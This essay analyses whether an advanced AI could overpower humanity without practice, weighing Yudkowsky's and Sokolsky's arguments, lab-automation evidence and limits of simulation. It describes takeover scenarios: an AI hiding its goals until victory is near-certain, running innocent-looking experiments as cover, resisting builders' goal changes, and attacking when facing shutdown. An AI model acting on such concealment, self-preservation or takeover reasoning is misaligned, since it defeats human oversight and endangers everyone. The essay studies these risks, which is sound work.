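# Whether an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at its first attempt, and what feedback does in safety engineering

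## Two first attempts: the AI's and its builders'

People make most complicated things work by trying them, seeing how they fail, and correcting them. A bridge, a vaccine or a piece of software that works reliably today usually came after a series of failures. Two arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from this fact. One is that an AI could not overthrow humanity, because it would have to carry out a hugely complicated plan that it had never practised. The other is that humans cannot make a very powerful AI safe, because the first serious failure may leave nobody able to build a corrected version.

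Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but they are hard to reconcile. If complicated things nearly always fail at first, the AI's plan should fail too, and anyone who expects the AI to succeed where its builders fail needs to explain why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, expects this outcome in *AGI ruin* (2022). He thinks that a capable enough system could overpower humanity at its first attempt, and that humans will get no second attempt at making such a system safe.

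The two questions are related. An AI that has to practise will sometimes get caught, and each time its builders will learn something useful, which they couldn't do if it needed no practice. So anyone who believes the AI would need many tries also has some reason for hope about the builders.

### The basic terms

Trial and error works well for finding which key opens a door, because a wrong key fails visibly, takes a few seconds and leaves the door as it was. It works badly for finding out which wild mushrooms are edible, because a wrong one can kill. A village can still learn this way, since the survivors remember who ate what, but someone who eats alone cannot.

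Feedback is information about an action's result that somebody uses to correct later actions. Someone who feels the shower run cold and turns the tap is using feedback. They can make the correction during the shower, without anything having to break first.

Iterative design means improving a product through repeated rounds of building, testing and fixing. A carpenter builds a chair, sits on it, notices that a back leg flexes and gives the next chair a thicker leg. AI developers work in much the same way. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI for general readers, says that developers currently cannot predict very well how a new system will behave, but eventually get it working by trying many approaches and adjusting after each failure.

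Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour what its builders intend. A misaligned AI has other goals. The word "goal" implies no feelings here. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does. A lorry driver who asks a navigation app for the shortest route and gets stuck in a village lane has met a small alignment problem, because the app's goal was not quite what the driver wanted. MIRI regards a different failure as more fundamental, in which training gives the system a goal that nobody chose. Similarly, a pupil who crams for an exam may learn the examiner's habits instead of the subject and still get the same marks as one who learned the subject.

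A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A pocket calculator is already that far ahead of everyone at arithmetic. A superintelligence would be that far ahead in science, planning and military strategy too.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophe in both arguments is either human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, defines "loss of control" slightly more broadly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the cases where regaining control is impossible would prevent people from learning from the failure. If a rogue AI set off an epidemic that killed millions of people, the survivors could still investigate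 it and build the next system differently.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they no longer really make any themselves. That could also be a serious danger, but it doesn't involve a plan, so there is no first attempt.

Experts disagree about how likely the active kind is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Capability and opportunity determine whether an AI could succeed without practice, while its propensity depends on whether its builders can align it without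 practice. Showing that an AI could win at its first attempt therefore doesn't show that any AI would try, and if a misaligned system could not win, people would still be alive and in charge to deal with it.

### Three meanings of "without trial and error"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "without trial and error", which can mean no earlier full run of the plan, no experiments at all, or no correction while the plan is under way.

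A gang planning to rob a bank it has never robbed before has had no earlier full run, but it may still have done plenty of experiments. It can time the guards' rounds, or buy the same model of lock and drill through it at home. It can also change its plan during the robbery. If a police car parks at the front, the robbers can leave by the back.

An attempt is a first attempt if the full plan has never been run before, even if parts of it have been tested. The gang has a good reason not to try a full run, since a failed robbery would put the bank on its guard, and an AI with a plan against humanity would have the same reason. In the edition of Yudkowsky's list that MIRI publishes, a misaligned AI gives no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain that its first open move will lead to victory. Until then it could run simulations, order laboratory work under an innocent pretext, and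 revise the plan whenever a step went wrong, and a catastrophe could still come at its first attempt.

Even a sound argument that the AI would need experiments therefore shows only that it would need time, equipment and cover, not that it would need a rehearsal. Those needs may be formidable obstacles. Experiments fail in ways that people notice, and parts that each pass their own test can still fail when combined, which a full run would reveal. But how serious these problems are depends on how many experiments the AI would need, how long they would take and how visible they would be.

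The builders also lack a full run, because they cannot let a superintelligence disempower them and then try again. They can do many experiments, but only on weaker systems. They might also lose the ability to correct the AI as they go. MIRI argues that if an AI becomes powerful before it has the right goal, it will try to prevent its builders from changing the goal, because a changed AI would no longer work towards the old one. On that view, the AI can still experiment and adjust its plan along the way, while the builders can only experiment.

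The AI can also choose when to move, whereas its builders may not even know which of their systems is the first that could overpower them. In MIRI's edition of the list, the AI moves when it sees little to gain from waiting another month.

This resolves much of the puzzle. The AI and its builders both face a first attempt, but on unequal terms, so it is consistent to expect one to succeed and the other to fail. The inequality does rest on assumptions. If AI systems will accept correction, or humans could enforce it, the builders regain the most useful kind of feedback.

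### How the debate began

The idea that humanity cannot learn about certain disasters by experiencing them was familiar in the nuclear age. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) wrote that nobody could check the long-term consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". He and four colleagues instead calculated the effects of several dozen possible wars, and concluded that smoke and dust would block enough sunlight to cause severe and prolonged cold.

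The United States and the Soviet Union had already exploded hundreds of megatons of nuclear weapons in the open air, and nobody had detected the predicted cooling, which seemed to be evidence against it. Sagan answered that the tests had been spread over many years and had taken place above scrub desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. A war would burn cities, nearly all at once. The tests used real weapons but still revealed very little about how a war would affect the climate.

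Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, turned the point into a general principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity as a whole can endure, such as the two world wars, the great epidemics, and the accidents at Chernobyl and at the chemical plant in Bhopal. Disasters of these types have happened many times, and people have shaped their attitudes to them by trial and error. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", Bostrom wrote, because nobody gets to learn from the error. He called it "unworkable" to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. He argued that people have to anticipate new types of threat and pay for prevention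 before anything has gone wrong.

Bostrom had already included "badly programmed superintelligence" in the paper's list of sudden ways intelligent life on Earth could end, which he ordered roughly by how probable he thought they were. It came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might all be living in. In his example, an AI's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

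The principle is hard to fault logically, because humanity, like a person who eats mushrooms alone, cannot learn from a fatal error. But it leaves open how much people can learn from smaller failures of a similar kind, or from careful design. Bostrom was fairly relaxed about accidents with runaway nanomachines (he worried more about malice), because engineers could take precautions such as making the machines depend on a rare chemical not found in nature.

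Twenty years later, in June 2022, Yudkowsky posted his list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would be lethal. It appeared on the internet forum LessWrong. The second and third items contain the two claims this debate is about.

In the second item, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonable means of influencing the world could gain overwhelming power without much difficulty and without relying on human infrastructure. In his illustration, the AI gets access to the internet and orders custom proteins from commercial suppliers. It bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix them, and the mixture forms a microscopic factory. The factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and kill everybody at the same time.

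The third item is that the builders must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could disempower them if it chose to. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would be satisfied with an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

A later item in the list offers an explanation, based on feedback, of why the AI should do better than its builders. In MIRI's edition, the argument is that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. An AI that wrongly expects a bridge to hold will find out when the bridge falls, and training will push it towards better predictions in general. If an AI behaves well in every test while its goal differs from what its builders had in mind, no failure reveals the difference. This is a good reason to expect an AI's skills to improve faster than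 its alignment, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed at a first attempt. An AI with excellent general beliefs can still be wrong about a particular machine that nobody has built before. In the same way, physicists who understood their bombs very well long overlooked what the smoke would do.

The story of the proteins neither mentions experiments nor rules them out. About a week after the list appeared, Sokolsky (2022) replied in *Contra EY* that it assumed an AI that could manage without much trial and error. The question takes its name from the reply's subtitle, "Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?"

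In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, followed the list with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review by Jakub Kraus (2025), finds neither of the book's claims proven, because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would win. The book and its online supplement are more explicit than the 2022 list about how such an AI would win. As Kraus reports, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to rely on simulations and existing data, to over-engineer its inventions so that they work despite remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Kraus grants that such methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make self-replicating microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately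 smarter than people.

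## The argument that an AI would need years of experiments

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* challenges Yudkowsky's story of the microscopic machines. Sokolsky agrees that a powerful AI would probably destroy humanity eventually, but disagrees about how quickly it could. If a takeover needs decades of laboratory work, people have decades to notice and prevent it.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

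1. Technologies with little earlier work behind them take decades of trial and error to become useful.
2. An AI runs on computers that cannot move, so for a very long time it would depend on human hands to do experiments and build things.
3. An AI that has to survive to reach its goal needs electricity, chips and spare parts. People run the supply chain that provides them, so the AI must replace those people before it attacks.
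4. Simulation cannot replace the experiments.
5. A takeover would therefore take at least 30 years from the first AGI, and people would have a chance to notice it coming.

### How long inventions take

Sokolsky starts with some very fast engineering. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. *Contra EY* sets these cases aside because the engineers were adding to decades of earlier work. An AI that had to invent microscopic factories would be more like the Wright brothers, who had very little to build on. Inventions of that sort took much longer:

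| Invention | What Sokolsky counts | Years | What else filled the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers' first work to the first mass-produced aircraft | 27 | Some 200,000 aircraft, built largely by hand, had already served in the First World War |
| Submarine | A working model in 1800 to the first sinking of a warship in 1863 | 63 | Long periods of weak demand |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 | 33 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission |
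| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis in 1984 to mass production | 36 | Little support from other scientists |
| Digital photography | First cameras to beating film on cost and quality | About 30 | Waiting for working cameras to become cheap |

Most of these figures don't measure how long the experiments took. Commenters on the post objected that nobody was pushing hard for submarines for much of those 63 years, and that the vaccine figure may include years between having the idea and finding a use for it. The bomb is the clearest case, because physicists weren't trying to build one for most of the 40 years. They built it less than seven years after the discovery of fission in late 1938.

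Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, makes a similar point about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on how much good AI could do. Scientists knew from the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing, although no experiment had to run that long. Some of the other delays involved laboratory work, since vaccine researchers had to learn how to get mRNA into cells without setting off a harmful immune reaction. A quicker thinker would have shortened all of these intervals, but the table doesn't show by how much.

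Sokolsky also cites a 2018 paper by Bloom, Jones and two other economists, who found that the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep improving its chips at the same rate. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would run into the same problem and need ever more resources. But the finding is also partly evidence against that conclusion, because the extra effort did keep progress going, and an AI could supply effort in bulk. Amodei imagines millions of copies of one system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies would help less if progress also depended on bigger machines and more factories.

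The AI may not need a new technology. One commenter on *Contra EY* expected an AI to combine many kinds of attack, including plenty of manipulation, with none certain to work. An AI using existing tools would be in Lockheed's position rather than the Wright brothers'. Sokolsky replied that people would notice the early attacks and might shut down the computers the AI runs on. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's scenario is different because it relies on one attack that nobody detects. An AI that uses existing technology may avoid years of experiments, but it has to defeat opponents who know that something is wrong.

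### What thinking cannot speed up

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, takes its main examples from ageing and particle physics. Kelly argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading every existing paper and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells grow at their own pace.

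A forum essay, *Limits to Learning*, applies this to a takeover. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, overtook centuries of human experience within days because it could play against itself as many times as needed. Nobody has a simulator for overthrowing humanity, so the essay says that an AI would have to collect the data "by trying and conspicuously failing". That claim is too strong, since an AI could test parts of its plan separately, and records of human wars, coups and frauds are data too. But the argument is a fair objection to the inference that AI will become superhuman at everything because it became superhuman at Go.

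Kelly grants that AI will make discovery significantly faster, so the useful question is how much faster. Amodei tries to answer it by asking what else progress needs once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei thinks that five things could limit the value of extra intelligence in the same way:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, hardware and other people
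- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- laws, habits and other constraints that people impose
- the laws of physics

Suppose one round of an experiment takes eight weeks: two for the cells to grow and six for people to plan it, analyse the result and agree on the next one. An AI that did all the thinking in a few minutes would cut the round to about two weeks, making it four times as fast. More intelligence would not shorten it further unless the AI found a faster experiment that answered the same question. Amodei expects AI to find such experiments quite often in the long run. For instance, a new method might let researchers use a dish of cells to answer a question that used to require live animals.

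Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is much less likely, because work with experiments and hardware takes an "irreducible" number of repetitions to learn things that nobody can deduce. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found even this too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of these obstacles.

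A tenfold speed-up would shorten Sokolsky's 30 years to three, but this conversion is rough because Amodei's figure covers all of biology, where thousands of projects can run in parallel. A single plan whose steps depend on each other would gain less from many copies of the AI. However, Amodei thinks a single new drug might take only about a year, including a few rounds of trial and error and the clinical trials. A misaligned AI wouldn't need clinical trials, but it might well need secrecy, which would slow it down in other ways.

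These delays would matter little if simulation could replace experiments. On this point, Sokolsky relies on a comment by another forum user. Chemistry follows quantum mechanics, and nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to calculate exactly how any large collection of atoms will behave. In the discussion of *Contra EY*, someone who simulates materials for a living confirmed that exact simulations are hopelessly slow, but said that approximate ones work quite well. Other commenters pointed out that a designer can stick to parts whose behaviour is easy to predict and leave a margin for error. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether a shelf will have to hold 20 kilograms or 40 can build one that holds 100.

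Electrical engineers already use quick, rough simulations while they design a circuit, then run a detailed one, which can take days, before paying a factory to make it. Sometimes the finished circuit still doesn't work. This is hard to avoid because, as Kelly explains, a simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check against reality whether the missing part mattered. The premise about simulation therefore holds in a weak form. Simulation won't replace every experiment, but it can replace many, and an AI that could infer more from existing data would need even fewer experiments.

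### Human hands in 2026

In 2022, an AI clearly depended on people to do physical work for it, but those people did not have to be knowing accomplices. People already do many things on behalf of others they have never met, as Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and many take their instructions by email. Amodei adds that an AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots.

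Since then, laboratories have begun to automate much of their routine work. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the results overnight with nobody in the room, and an AI system proposes the next round of experiments. According to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), the lab completes these rounds roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. *Nature* corrected the 2023 paper on the lab's best-known result, dozens of supposedly new materials, after outside scientists questioned whether they were new and whether the data supported the claims.

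In biology, OpenAI connected GPT-5, a model it has since surpassed, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells. The process has many ingredients, and their interactions are hard to predict. GPT-5 designed the experiments, interpreted the results and chose what to try next. R&D World reports that it ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, such a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team runs dozens. The resulting recipe was 40% cheaper than the previous best, according to the project's technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

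This project undermines the premise about hands, because the AI needed few human hands. It supports the premise about trial and error, because the AI needed a great many experiments even to improve a process that people already understood fairly well. A Google project described in October 2026 supports a similar conclusion. Its AI system designed molecules, tested them with a liquid-handling robot, and picked out one that seemed better than the rest. A control experiment then showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round (Zhang Mengran, 2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese newspaper report). Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

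Other systems are further from working alone. AutoLabs is a set of AI agents that turn a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. In a test of five increasingly difficult experiments, the agents nearly always loaded the instructions correctly, but the robot fully carried out only two, according to R&D World.

Running an economy takes machines that can unload a lorry, replace a pump or find the source of a strange smell, whereas a laboratory robot repeats a few movements at a fixed bench. Humanoid robots are the most obvious candidates, and their numbers have grown very quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. Far fewer do useful work, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment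 Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of a robotics company, that at most a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working, and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, had three robots at its flagship customer.

Companies plan to use more humanoid robots. The logistics company GXO has agreed to put up to 1,000 of them into its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). People would still do most of the work that requires moving around and coping with surprises.

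*Contra EY* also quotes a commenter who explains why factories would pose a problem for an AI. A highly automated factory makes one particular product. People have to adjust the machines before it can make another, and they also bring in raw materials, move half-finished goods between production lines and test the results. Even a modern chip factory takes around 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. An AI that hacked the factory's computers would control production of the existing product, but would have to wait a long time to make anything else.

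### The supply chain, and an AI that need not survive

Sokolsky uses an old example about a pencil to show how much the AI would have to replace. Making a pencil takes wood, graphite from Sri Lanka, rubber from Indonesia, and the saws, ships, railways and power stations that bring them together. Tens of millions of people contribute without meeting. A data centre is much harder to make than a pencil, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon run out of electricity and spare parts.

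A commenter replied that making a few pencils by hand is much easier than setting up a pencil industry. An AI that needed only a small number of special machines might likewise manage with much less than the world economy. It is very hard to say how much less, because nobody has tried to keep a chip factory running with a small fraction of its suppliers.

A more serious weakness is that the supply chain protects people from extinction better than it protects them from losing control. An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Another commenter suggested that an AI would therefore dominate people first instead of exterminating them. If people could never regain control, this would already be a catastrophe, and the AI could then take its time building robots with human labour. It would still have to keep billions of people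 from rebelling or sabotaging the machines, so its dependence on them would remain a real weakness, but it wouldn't have to wait 30 years before taking over.

Sokolsky also considers an AI that doesn't care about surviving as long as all humans die, and so doesn't need a supply chain. *Contra EY* mentions methods such as tricking a nuclear power into launching its missiles and creating a deadly new disease. It answers that people could already do some of these things without AI, so AI adds only somewhat to the danger, and that the rest need decades of experiments. The first part of that answer is unconvincing because, as one commenter noted, few people are able to do such things, and most of those few don't want to. An AI that did want to, and could keep trying for years, would add a lot to the danger even if it invented nothing.

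An AI without a death wish might also gamble. A commenter imagined that a system about to be shut down or given a different goal might prefer an attack that would probably fail to doing nothing, which would certainly fail. Suppose a successful attack would achieve all of the AI's aims and a failed attack would achieve none. Attacking is then the better choice whenever the chance of success is greater than the share of its aims it could still achieve by submitting. If that share is zero, even a 2% chance is enough. If the AI could secure a tenth of its aims through a deal, it would need better than a 10% chance. Another commenter made roughly this reply, and added that an AI which still depends on huge data centres and the most advanced chip factories would probably destroy itself and its goal by attacking.

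An attack is easier to launch if the AI doesn't need to survive it, but the attack then has to do more damage. An AI that survives can stop people from recovering, so it doesn't have to kill all of them. If the AI perished in its own attack, any human survivors could slowly rebuild, and they would know what had gone wrong. The attack would therefore have to kill everyone or do irreparable damage at the first attempt. That would require a very reliable weapon, so Sokolsky's point about experiments applies again. A failed attempt could still kill an enormous number of people.

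### Thirty years, and whether anyone would notice

In 2022, Sokolsky forecast that AGI would arrive around 2040. During a few peaceful years afterward, people would mock the researchers who had warned about AI. The AI would then spend at least 30 years persuading humanity to let it run complicated experiments and take over the supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards. Once it no longer needed human help, it would destroy humanity.

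This forecast weakens the idea that people would notice. In the story, they see every experiment and help with many of them, but don't see the purpose. A commenter on *Contra EY* suggested that a smart enough AI would choose innocent-looking experiments that also brought great benefits. The Ginkgo project shows that such work would look normal, because a company already has good reasons to let an AI run thousands of experiments on proteins. Another commenter thought secrecy might hold the AI back a great deal, but expected an AI with willing human help to do research considerably faster than people do. The AI would work faster in the open, where people could inspect its experiments, than in secret, where it would still risk discovery.

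Time would be valuable even if nobody understood the danger at first, because somebody might find the hidden purpose in year 12 or learn how to align AI systems in the meantime. In another forum debate, *We will be around in 30 years*, a commenter argued that the AI would have "the same problem as we have", since it too must get its plan right on the first try and would need to run lots of experiments undetected. Others thought this would give people a long period in which they could switch the AI off. Their opponents answered that people would be unable to tell honest help from dishonest help.

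Several of Sokolsky's forecasts are out of date. OpenAI and Ginkgo chose to let AI run complex experiments within four years of the post, without the decades of persuasion Sokolsky expected and before anyone had built the kind of AI that Sokolsky had in mind. Human hands are also no longer an AI's only way of acting on the physical world, though Sokolsky expected them to remain so for a very long time. The date of 2040 for AGI now looks late to many people in the field. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most subjects could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

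The evidence on robots is more mixed. *Contra EY* described them as following pre-programmed routines on prepared courses, and said that building enough robot factories would take years of human labour. It did take years, but not many. The Chinese company AgiBot says that it built six prototypes in 2023 and delivered its 20,000th robot in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). More than 300 of its robots started work at a theme park on the same day. The forecast that AI will need decades before it can run its own supply chain remains untested, and nothing in 2026 comes close to that. But the robots are arriving before AGI, and human companies are paying for them. If that continues, much of the work that Sokolsky expects to take 30 years after AGI could be finished before AGI arrives.

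## What can be worked out without new experiments

Sokolsky's 30 years would shrink if an AI could learn most of what it needs from existing observations. Yudkowsky made a bold case for this in a 2008 short story. In the story, aliens make stars flicker to send Earth a series of pictures, one every ten years. The people on Earth, who are cleverer than we are, use the time between pictures to work out the physics of the aliens' universe. Eventually they trick an alien into building tiny machines for them. The people stand for an AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens for its builders.

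Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time, whereas Isaac Newton described gravity as a force between masses.

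### Many theories fit three frames

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, thinks the claim is wrong or at least misleading. An apple that speeds up as it falls is what Newton's theory predicts, but plenty of other theories predict it too. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Perhaps things just accelerate unless something stops them.

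Newton's theory even looks like a poor guess, because two apples falling side by side don't seem to attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies somewhere outside the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts, and titotal says nobody does that sort of experiment by accident.

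General relativity is harder still to detect. Near the Earth's surface it changes Newton's answer by a fraction of about GM/(rc²), or 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, r is the distance to its centre and c is the speed of light. At 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. The correction to that distance is about 15 trillionths of a metre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is more than 60 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, because the AI doesn't know the Earth's mass, and Newton's law with a very slightly heavier planet would produce the same three frames.

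This arithmetic doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim if the claim is only about which theories the AI would list. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein used it, and a superintelligence could do the same before it saw any apples. A commenter on the post suggested that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to anyone fluent enough in the mathematics. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, and that someone programming a falling apple would use a constant downward pull instead of either theory. The commenter answered that a theory can be simple to state but laborious to compute, which seems right.

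But listing a theory is much easier than confirming it. A detective can list the murderer by listing everyone in the city, but still has to work out which name is right. Each yes-or-no answer, or bit, can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 ideal answers would pick out one suspect, or one theory, from about a billion. A photograph contains millions of bits, but most of them don't help to choose between theories. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on reveals no more than a cheap one.

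Observation plays a larger role in the story than its moral suggests. The people have to make major changes to their best theory of the aliens' physics after seeing the third picture. Before planning their escape, they also get into the aliens' computer network, where they read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens have already done. A real AI would start with such papers. titotal accepts that no real system would have as little information as one that had seen three frames, so the apple dispute settles very little about takeover. It does show that a large amount of data can lack the particular measurement an inventor needs.

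### Learning the rules and using them

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, has a more general argument against the need for practice. In Ruthenis's model, a skill is a collection of rules of thumb, each of which says that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Call the structure of the environment E and the goal G. People who think practice is indispensable believe that the rules of thumb also depend on a set of practice runs, T. But the environment determines how the practice runs turn out, so they contain no new information for someone who already knows E. The rules of thumb, h, therefore depend only on the environment and the goal:

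h = f(E, G)

Someone who had forgotten how to play noughts and crosses and read the rules again would quickly see, without playing any games, that the centre is a good first move, because four of the eight winning lines pass through it.

The argument is sound if the AI knows E, so the dispute is then about how it would learn E. The rules of noughts and crosses are short and fully known, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how a living cell or a government in a crisis behaves. Ruthenis grants that people usually have to infer the rules from what they observe, and that practice is often the most efficient way to do so.

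The model also describes only the information available, not the effort needed to use it. A chess player who knows all the rules has enough information to find the best move, but usually cannot find it. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go and still needed practice games against itself, all played inside a computer. An AI that knows how an environment works can rehearse privately in the same way, but an AI that lacks this knowledge has to observe the environment itself.

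Ruthenis argues that the builders could likewise learn to align a superintelligence before building one, if they studied the problem thoroughly enough. This is consistent, but the builders would again need to know E, which for them includes how a superintelligence's mind works. An AI planning against humanity can read thousands of years of human history and a great deal of psychology, while humans have no records of how superintelligences behave.

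### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways an AI could manage with fewer experiments. The one that takes the fewest resources is to think harder about existing data, and the main example is general relativity.

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves a little with every orbit. Newton's theory accounted for most of this movement but left about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's equations gave the missing amount in November 1915, and they contained no number he could have adjusted to fit. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right, before Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested it on starlight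 passing the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. They think scientists demand new data mainly because people fool themselves so easily about old data.

The history is less favourable to pure thought than this suggests. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity, and that scientists blamed it on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, since astronomers had found Neptune by the same kind of reasoning. They could not tell from Mercury's orbit alone whether they had missed a planet or got the law wrong.

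In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations for general relativity, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's in weak gravity. Their replacement predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly, among other faults, and Einstein needed two years to return to the right approach. This was trial and error on paper, with an old measurement providing some of the feedback. A much faster thinker might have made and corrected the same mistakes in an afternoon.

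In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun bends starlight and got half the correct amount, so anyone who had acted on that early version of his theory would have made errors. The supplement's claim that the theory was tested after eight years is correct only if the years are counted from 1911, because the test came less than four years after the finished theory.

Even the finished theory depended on experiments that other people had done. It assumes that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Zahavy recounts that Newton checked this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and that the physicist Loránd Eötvös later got to about one part in a billion. Old data could replace new experiments because somebody had already measured the right things very carefully. An AI designing a microscopic factory would benefit in the same way only where chemists have already measured what it needs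 to know.

### Other substitutes for experiment

AI systems can sometimes learn to control a robot entirely in simulation, but only because engineers already understand how motors and joints move.

An AI could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 tests cuts the random error to a tenth of a single test's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. But repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. If a drug is harmless until the liver turns it into a poison, testing it on 10,000 dishes of skin cells won't reveal the danger.

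Another option is to put many questions into one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards. Designers of space probes do something like this, packing in as many instruments as they can because launches are so expensive. A superintelligence would be well equipped for the thinking needed to untangle the results, but it could not separate the effects of two causes that always change together. For example, a cook who always adds salt and lemon juice together can't tell from those meals which one ruined the soup.

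Better equipment can speed up all later work. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that makes every drug an AI wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio. Developing such a bacterium would itself take experiments. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and machines, after about 11 years of slower work.

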